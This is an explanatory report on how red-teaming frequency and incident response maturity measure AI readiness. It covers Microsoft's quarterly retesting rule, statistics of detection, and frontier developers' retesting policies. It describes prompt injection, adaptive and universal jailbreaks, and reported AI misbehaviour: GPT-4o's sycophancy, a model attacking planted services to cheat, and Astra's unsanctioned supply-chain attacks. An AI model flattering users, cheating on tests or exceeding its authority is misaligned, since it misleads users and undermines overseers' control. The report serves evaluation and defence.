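# Red-teaming frequency and incident response maturity as measures of AI system readiness

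## What red-teaming, incident response and readiness mean

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find flaws before they cause harm. Incident response is the people, plans and tools an organisation uses to detect, contain, repair, report and learn from failures. Developers, regulators and buyers use both as evidence of readiness, meaning that a system is fit to deploy, rely on or buy. They look at how often red-teaming happens and how well developed, or mature, the incident response is. US agencies now call advanced AI "super intelligence", or "SI".

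### Red-teaming, benchmarks and penetration tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The order's examples included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse, so the term covers more than security.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a score. AdvBench, for instance, is a public set of 520 prompts that request harmful output. Because the items stay the same, evaluators can compare two models, or one model on two dates. Red team members instead change their approach according to what the system does, and they usually attack the whole product, including its tools and data connections. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the aim of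 red-teaming as going beyond model-level benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete systems.

Red-teaming is not always clearly distinct from benchmarking. Some red teams use software to generate and send attacks in bulk, which looks a lot like benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. This matters when counting exercises, because a company could rerun one script every week and report it as weekly red-teaming.

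A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, usually through weak software, settings or passwords. AI red-teaming borrows from penetration testing but also looks for failures that involve no break-in. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who talks a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's data. On the network this looks like an ordinary, successful request, so a tester who checks only for intrusions would miss it.

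Cadence is how often an organisation repeats its red-teaming. The organisation may test on scheduled dates, in response to triggers, or both. A trigger is a change or event, such as a new model version or a new tool, that requires a new test whatever the date. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) holds that red-teaming must be repeated, especially when the application's structure changes.

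### AI incidents, with and without an attacker

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds, whether or not an attacker is involved. A near miss is an event that did not cause an incident but foreseeably could have.

Published definitions of an AI incident differ. In *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon propose two categories, attacks on AI systems and harm that results from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers "control incidents", in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The AI is the source of a control incident, whereas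 a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies consider an agent instructed even when it obeys a malicious instruction planted in its input, an attack known as prompt injection, so they do not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Meghnagi and colleagues, who write for security teams, count only compromises through attacks. Two operators with identical records could therefore report different numbers of incidents if they use different definitions.

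OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was an incident that involved no attacker. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

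The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candour, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

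OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and this case involved none. OpenAI also reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and it expected this update to be "fairly subtle". A developer that uses its own estimate of a change's size to decide whether to red-team will not red-team a large change that it mistakes for a small one.

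### The stages of response and three intervals

The standard US description of incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, now in its third revision. Its authors, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, arrange the work under six functions. Three of them are preparation:

- Govern: set the policy, the responsibilities and the authority to act.
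- Identify: understand the organisation's current risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.

The response itself consists of the other three:

- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: act on a detected incident, which includes containing it, investigating it and telling those who need to know.
- Recover: restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

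Lessons from all six functions feed a process of continuous improvement. The previous version, from 2012, showed incident response as a cycle, with lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that shares its lessons only at the end may share them too late.

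The publication is about cybersecurity, and its six functions contain nothing specific to AI. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to the publication as future work, so revision 3 is still current.

Three intervals roughly measure performance. Containment here means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by halting an agent or revoking its access. The GPT-4o dates illustrate these intervals.

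| Interval | Starts at | Ends at | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start of the incident | Its discovery | About three days |
| Time to contain | Discovery | The incident's being stopped | Hours to the first patch; about two days to full withdrawal |
| Time to notify | Discovery | Telling those affected or the authorities | About two days to a statement on OpenAI's website |

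The last figure uses 29 April as the date of the statement, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The middle row has two answers because the patch reduced the behaviour, but only the withdrawal removed it. An operator can make its response look faster by choosing the earlier endpoint.

A worse problem with detection times is that an average includes only the incidents somebody noticed. An organisation with poor monitoring may report few incidents and short detection times because its slowest cases are never counted. Detection times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the organisation monitors.

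### Confirming a repair

Engineers check a repair to ordinary software by replaying the input that caused the failure, because the same input gives the same output. Microsoft's April 2026 blog post *Incident response for AI* explains why this does not work for AI. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks among the candidates at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next.

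*The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts under different random seeds (the numbers that start the random selection) and temperatures (a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses). Judging each prompt by a single run misclassified 7.6% of them. The study recommends at least three runs per prompt, at which agreement reached 95%. It also found behaviour most stable at temperature zero, but many products do not run at that setting.

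Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in five, and an engineer applies a fix that does nothing. A single rerun will still look clean four times out of five. The engineer needs 14 clean reruns in a row before the chance of a false all-clear drops below 5%.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 299 clean trials when the failure rate is 1%. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives 2,995. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough for the 1% rate but far too few for the 0.1% rate.

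The arithmetic applies to red-teaming as well as to repairs. Kaur adds that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often a method breaks unsafe systems than safe ones. If a hypothetical method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a safe system is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to produce a clean result. If the method succeeds against 90% of both, finding nothing is no evidence either way, and repeating the exercise every week does not help. A count of exercises leaves out the quality of the attacks, which may matter more.

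Staff can check repairs during a watch period, in which they keep testing and monitoring the system under varied conditions. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for a watch period after each of three stages, with written criteria for closing it. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Within a day, they extend the blocks to related inputs. Over the following days or weeks, they correct the filters or the model. Microsoft also wants responders to be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause.

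Meghnagi and colleagues note that changing a system prompt, filter or model to repair one failure can also alter behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. They recommend regression testing, which means rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks to confirm that the repair fixes the vulnerability without creating another or impairing legitimate use. Since the original failure may not be reproducible, investigators depend on stored prompts, outputs and tool calls. An operator that kept no such logs, perhaps for good privacy reasons, may never establish what happened.

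### Maturity levels and readiness

A maturity level is a grade on an ordered scale of how reliably an organisation performs a practice. At the bottom of a typical scale, staff improvise. At higher levels they have a written plan, then they also rehearse it, and then they measure its results and use them to improve it. A common form of rehearsal is the tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through their response to an invented incident. Published scales differ in their levels and criteria, and SP 800-61 does not define a scale.

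The grade describes an organisation's habits, not any model's behaviour, and it depends a good deal on who awards it. Meghnagi and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 21% of organisations claimed to have a mature governance model for AI agents. That figure is self-reported, and an outside auditor checking the claims against evidence might arrive at a different one.

Readiness is a dated judgement that a system and its operator are fit for a stated use. The date matters because systems change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and testing one version did not test the next. The operator matters because the risk from the same model differs between a company that can switch it off in minutes and one that learns of failures from its customers. The use matters because it affects how serious a failure is. Microsoft gives the example that inaccurate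 medical information is a more serious failure than inaccurate trivia, even if the same model produces both. A statement that a model "is ready", with no version, operator, use or date, is too vague to check.

### Why the two measures go together

Testing finds some flaws before they do harm, and incident response limits the harm from flaws that testing misses, so neither can replace the other.

Incident response begins only after something has gone wrong, and some harm is irreversible. It may also be slow compared with the system. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which is quick for a product of that size, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's general user base.

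Testing provides little evidence about rare harms. Kaur calculated that when a harm occurs less than about once in 70,000 trials, even 100,000 independent trials without a failure cannot shift the odds between that failure rate and half that rate by a factor of two. The calculation assumes a fixed set of prompts, and a more discriminating attack would provide stronger evidence. Still, no red team can try everything. Feffer and Sinha (2024) wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

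Government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom drew a similar conclusion about agents in joint guidance issued on 1 May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. As quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, they advise organisations to assume, until evaluation methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

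Red-teaming and incident response also inform each other. A red team can attack the monitoring and shutdown controls that incident response depends on, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend doing so before those controls go into use. Incidents, in turn, reveal problems that testers had not thought to look for. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

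## Microsoft's rule: retest high-risk agents every quarter

Microsoft's rule is that organisations should red-team high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months, with an extra test after a significant change, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. The rule comes from *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence*, a task in the company's Zero Trust Workshop. Zero trust is a security approach in which an organisation keeps checking users, devices and software instead of trusting whatever is already inside its network. Microsoft added a part on AI to the workshop because agents create new places where trust can fail, such as between a user and an agent, or between a model and its data.

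The rule is advice. Microsoft calls the intervals "a reasonable starting cadence" and offers no data showing that 90 days is better than 60 or 120. Quarterly testing is also a condition of AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents.

The rule requires repeat tests because an agent's model, system prompt, tools and grounding data (the documents or records it consults when it answers) can all change after it is tested at deployment. Suppose a company has an agent that summarises invoices, and later lets it send email. Before the change, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could at worst have spoiled a summary. Now it could make the agent email the company's records to a stranger, even though the model is the same.

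Microsoft rates the work as medium effort with little effect on users, because the tests run in a controlled environment. The organisation has to set the schedule, put someone in charge of it, give the results to the people who fix the problems, and compare each round with earlier ones.

### Risk tiers, rate of change, and old and new attacks

A risk tier is a group of agents that an organisation judges to be about equally dangerous if they fail. The rule does not define the tiers, so organisations grade their own agents. They might consider what data an agent can read, what it can do without a person's approval, and whether anyone can undo its actions. By these criteria, an agent that drafts replies for staff to check would rank below one that issues refunds by itself. An organisation can also halve an agent's scheduled tests by moving it down a tier, so a claim that a company "tests its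 high-risk agents quarterly" means little without its list of high-risk agents.

The interval should also depend on how often the agent changes. Microsoft wants high-risk agents with frequent updates tested more often than stable, low-risk ones, but it gives no separate interval for a high-risk agent that has been unchanged for a year or a low-risk agent that is updated every week. Extra tests after changes partly cover the low-risk agent, if someone recognises which weekly changes are significant.

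Each round should include the attacks from the original deployment test and any that the security team has added since. The old attacks show whether a protection that used to work has stopped working (a regression). Repeating them also allows a fair comparison between dates. The new attacks can reveal flaws that were there from the start but nobody knew how to look for.

Microsoft blurs this distinction when it calls it a security regression if an agent that passed every scenario at deployment fails new ones after a model update. The old version might have failed the new scenarios too. To find out, the team has to keep the old version and run the new scenarios on both.

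### How long a flaw stays hidden

Some simple mathematics shows what a shorter interval buys. Suppose that a flaw appears at a random moment, that tests take place every *T* days, and that each test has a probability *p* of finding the flaw, regardless of what happened in earlier tests. The average wait for the next test is half an interval, or *T*/2. On average it takes 1/*p* tests to find the flaw, so another 1/*p* − 1 intervals pass after the first test. The expected time to discovery is therefore:

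*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The table gives the result in days, rounded.

| Interval between tests | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 67 | 11 | 4 |
| 30 days | 285 | 45 | 18 |
| 90 days | 855 | 135 | 55 |
| 180 days | 1,710 | 270 | 110 |

If each quarterly test has an even chance of finding a flaw, discovery takes 135 days on average, which is longer than the interval between tests. Testing monthly cuts this to 45 days. Keeping the quarterly schedule but raising the chance of detection to 90% cuts it to 55 days, with a third as many tests. A weekly scan with a 10% chance of detection takes 67 days, longer than the improved quarterly test. Test frequency alone is therefore a poor measure of how quickly an organisation finds its flaws.

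Some flaws also take longer than average to find. When *p* is 0.5, one flaw in 16 goes undetected through four quarterly tests, or about a year. The formula covers only the time to discovery. Repair takes additional time, and an attacker may find the flaw first.

A security team can estimate *p* by planting flaws in a copy of the agent and counting how many the red team finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

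The assumption that each test is independent of the last is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose a red team runs the same attacks every quarter, and these attacks always find the same half of all flaws and miss the rest. The first test has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, as in the middle column of the table, but if it misses a flaw, so will every later test. The team finds half of the flaws after an average of 45 days and never finds the others, so the expected time to discovery across all flaws is infinite, not 135 days.

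Real cases fall between these two. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so repeating an attack can expose some flaws it missed before. New attacks help much more because they can reach flaws the old ones could not. New testers probably help too, since a team that invents its own attacks every quarter may keep returning to the same ideas.

### What a clean round can rule out

Microsoft's rule doesn't specify how many trials each quarterly round needs, and a round with few trials can miss a common failure. By Kaur's formula, even 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

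For an agent with 10,000 uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day, or 9,000 before the next quarterly test. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, because 1% is only the highest rate the test has failed to rule out. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 30,000 clean trials. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm each failure would do.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of how people use the system, but attackers choose their inputs and try again when they fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

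OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, gives both kinds of result. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection through outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual queries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a single scenario. This was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure can be calculated from the other, but a reader who saw only the 99.79% would probably underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

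Even a result of zero applies only to the situations in the test. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted two services nearby that it could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this "does not establish" that the model would respect every limit on its authority elsewhere. On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a new evaluation. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software or services that others depend on, known as supply-chain attacks, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct because the tests covered different situations.

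### How tests go stale

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as attackers invent new methods and developers train their models to resist the old ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero after using old attacks or general-purpose attack software. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

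Two of the defences faced both kinds of test on the same benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The study also included an online competition in which over 500 participants collectively beat the defences in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks always failed.

Nasr and colleagues established that a near-zero score on a fixed test is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who studies the defence. Their results do not mean that attackers beat commercial products 90% of the time, because they tested each defence separately and a commercial product usually combines several. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

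AISI estimates the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using an attack that was already public. For the later model, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

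The improvement was uneven. AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. A red team that tested only biological requests would have greatly overestimated how well that model resisted jailbreaks.

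AISI also found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. This supports Microsoft's advice to retest after a model upgrade, because a more capable model is not necessarily a safer one.

The most recent timings, from 2026, differ widely. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of the safety policies and the reasoning of the model that monitored for misuse, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. By contrast, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming its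 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This is the developer's own summary, and the total hours of several teams are not comparable with the time one expert needs to find a jailbreak, but it is a reason not to assume that experts will break every new model within hours.

New techniques can make old timings obsolete. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An agent that passed every known attack in January had not been tested against this one. If its owner had changed nothing since, a rule that required retesting only when the agent changes would not have led to a new test.

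OpenAI's testing of Astra shows the value of combining old and new attacks. OpenAI found no material regressions when it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, but when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

The same system card shows how a fixed test can exaggerate progress. On a set of adversarial prompts seeking help with high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. But OpenAI had instructed the attacking models that wrote the prompts to break past GPT models, so it expected the older models to do badly, and this explains part of the gap. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes Astra's high score more convincing. OpenAI also retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models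 passed them almost completely, so the tests could no longer distinguish between models.

### Calendar, triggers or continuous testing

A fixed schedule is the easiest retesting arrangement to check from outside, since an auditor can compare it with the dates of the test reports. Scheduled tests also pick up changes that nobody inside the organisation noticed, such as a new attack technique, a supplier's unannounced update or a gradual shift in how people use the agent. However, a flaw introduced the day after a quarterly test will go untested for almost three months.

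Triggers shorten that delay for the changes an organisation knows about. If a flaw arrives with an update, and the team tests the update at once as well as on schedule, the expected time to discovery falls to (1 − *p*) × *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). With quarterly tests and *p* = 0.5, that is 68 days instead of 135. With *p* = 0.9, it is five to six days instead of 55. A trigger therefore removes a larger share of the delay when the test is better at finding the flaw.

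But a trigger depends on someone judging a change significant, and OpenAI expected its April 2025 GPT-4o update to be subtle. A more objective trigger might be any change to the model version, the tools or the agent's permissions, whatever its expected effect. Some frontier developers also use increases in computing power as a trigger. Objective triggers will, however, set off many tests that find nothing.

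Under Microsoft's rule, a company with 20 high-risk and 80 lower-risk agents would run 240 scheduled rounds of testing a year, or roughly one every working day. If all 100 agents used the same model, each upgrade would add 100 rounds. Five upgrades in a year, about the rate at which OpenAI updated GPT-4o, would add 500. Few companies could staff that with human red teams, so most of the work would have to be automated.

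Microsoft recommends automation for this reason. Its Foundry Control Plane, a product for managing many agents, can schedule red-teaming scans, monitor agents for changes in behaviour and collect the results in one place. Microsoft sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in frequent scanning. Its argument is still reasonable, because testing is likely to fall behind schedule if each team has to remember to run its own tests.

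Continuous scanning nearly eliminates the wait for the next test. It does not help with flaws that the scanner cannot find, and the independence assumption fails most badly when the same scanner runs every day. Nasr and colleagues considered people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, although large-scale human testing is expensive and some testers are much better than others. Continuous scanning also produces a steady supply of findings that someone has to read and sort.

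Automated searches for new attacks can be expensive too. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one AI processor for about 80 years. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. For Astra, OpenAI estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red-teaming. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. A company testing a customer-service agent would need only a tiny fraction of this computing. It can also reduce waste with a tool AISI released in 2026, which continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

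Combining automated and human testing is probably the most sensible approach. Automated scans can rerun old attacks after every change and as often as the budget allows, while skilled testers can spend the quarterly round on new attacks, starting with the agents that could do the most damage. The quarterly deadline then sets the maximum interval between tests for agents that seem not to have changed. Microsoft's rule allows this approach, but an organisation could also comply by running one weak automated scan every 90 days. Anyone who treats quarterly testing as evidence of readiness needs to know which of these the organisation does.

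### Testing the model and testing the system

A more basic objection is that frequent tests may target the wrong thing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in the model and neglects the people, processes and other software around it. The paper proposes both model-level red-teaming and system-level red-teaming, which follows the whole project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

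They also object that companies usually begin red-teaming after they have built the system. By then it is late to ask whether the task needed AI at all, or whether the agent should have had access to payments. More frequent testing does not solve this, because testers take the design as given in every round. Majumdar and colleagues add that red-teaming becomes a performance if nobody tracks and prioritizes the findings, fixes the problems and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones.

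Other system-level questions do need asking repeatedly. In *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar list several for deployment and maintenance, including whether staff can reverse a failed update, whether monitoring would detect a slow decline in the agent's answers, whether false alarms are so frequent that staff overlook real ones, and whether incident procedures written for ordinary IT work for an AI failure. A red team could send the model thousands of prompts every quarter without answering any of these questions.

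Testing the model by itself is also useful, because a flaw in a model can affect every product built on it, and finding it once may protect many users. A test without the outer safeguards shows what would happen if those safeguards failed. OpenAI runs many of its tests this way to check that the model's own behaviour is acceptable. Majumdar and colleagues describe the two levels of testing as complementary.

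Developers have also partly met the objection in practice by attacking the model and its safeguards together. In its automated search, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak with which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when the safeguards were not blocking anything. In OpenAI's initial red-teaming of the protected system, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it no longer succeeded. A test of the model alone would have produced only the 83.0% figure, which greatly overstates the risk from that attack, and would not have shown that one attempt in ten was getting past the safeguards.

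This is still a test of the developer's system, and a customer's system may have different protections. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go beyond what the user intended, and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. It does not apply this monitoring in its Chat Completions API, which connects other companies' software to the model, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, the Responses API, OpenAI can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Customers also add their own data, tools and permissions. The developer's results may therefore not hold for a customer's agent, so the customer has to test that agent, as Microsoft's rule recommends.

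## When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind retest their models

Microsoft's rule is for organisations that deploy agents. The companies that build the underlying models publish their own retesting rules in frontier safety policies. In these policies, developers explain how they will keep the most severe risks from their models acceptably low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have since published such a policy.

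The retesting rules in these policies mostly concern capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or automate AI research. The results help a developer decide how strong its safeguards must be. Red-teaming then shows whether a user can get past those safeguards, and it can follow a different schedule. Anthropic continually tests its safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal for automated red-teaming almost three months early. The goal was for automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks of Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws.

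### Effective compute and the first rules

The first policies of all three companies used effective compute as a trigger for retesting. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a developer uses three times as much computation, and better algorithms make each unit three times as productive, effective compute grows ninefold.

The original rules were:

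- **Anthropic (September 2023):** retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.
- **OpenAI (December 2023):** retest whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI (2023) put this in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
- **Google DeepMind (May 2024):** aim to retest after every sixfold increase, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

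How often a compute trigger fires depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a trigger set at a *k*-fold increase fires every 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. The table gives this interval for three growth rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| 9× | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
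| 81× | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The last two growth rates come from an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, making it 81-fold, and would halve all the intervals. The main advantage of a compute trigger over a calendar is that testing speeds up when development does.

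In practice, deadlines probably prompted more retests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than growth in compute did. Effective compute would have had to grow more than 256-fold a year to reach Anthropic's fourfold trigger before its three-month deadline. For Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger, the figure is almost 1,300-fold. OpenAI's rule had no fixed deadline, although its trigger was the most sensitive of the three.

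A developer that tests at intervals also needs a safety margin, since a model can become dangerous between tests. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and the level of concern. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, it would take 15.5 months to use up that buffer, and the next test would come well before then. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

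### What a compute trigger misses

Effective compute describes how a developer trained a model, so it stays the same when someone gives the finished model a new tool, wider permissions or more time to work, or when many copies work together. OpenAI, for example, combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. Evaluating one agent working for an hour might reveal little about such a system, but no compute trigger would require a new evaluation.

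OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

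Another problem is that dangerous abilities may not grow smoothly. In 2023, OpenAI said it did not call its policy a "responsible scaling policy" because capability can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. Effective compute is meant to include better algorithms, but the developer has to estimate how much they contribute. An estimate based on general performance could easily miss a jump in one dangerous skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

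A calendar deadline partly makes up for these gaps, provided that the testers give the model whatever tools have appeared since the last test.

### Anthropic: risk reports and conditional pauses

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended its deadline from three months to six. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

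Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the models' capabilities and behavior, the protections in place and whether the remaining risk is justified. It covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automating research. These include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

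Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

These rules set deadlines for publishing, not for running a particular test. They also depend heavily on Anthropic's judgement, because the 30 days begin when the company determines that an internal model is riskier, rather than when staff start using it. The policy sets no deadline for that determination.

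The February rewrite also changed what happens after a bad result. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Google DeepMind likewise planned in 2024 to put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, if a model reached a threshold before its protections were ready. Anthropic has now dropped its unilateral commitment. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

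- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It would delay until its own protections were at least as good.

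Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if developers with weaker protections carried on and set the pace. The argument is serious, but acting on it weakens retesting as a safeguard. Outside those two situations, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide what to do about a worrying result. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

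Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November 2026, it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Such a pause does not by itself stop Anthropic's own staff from using a new model.

### OpenAI: a review at each stage

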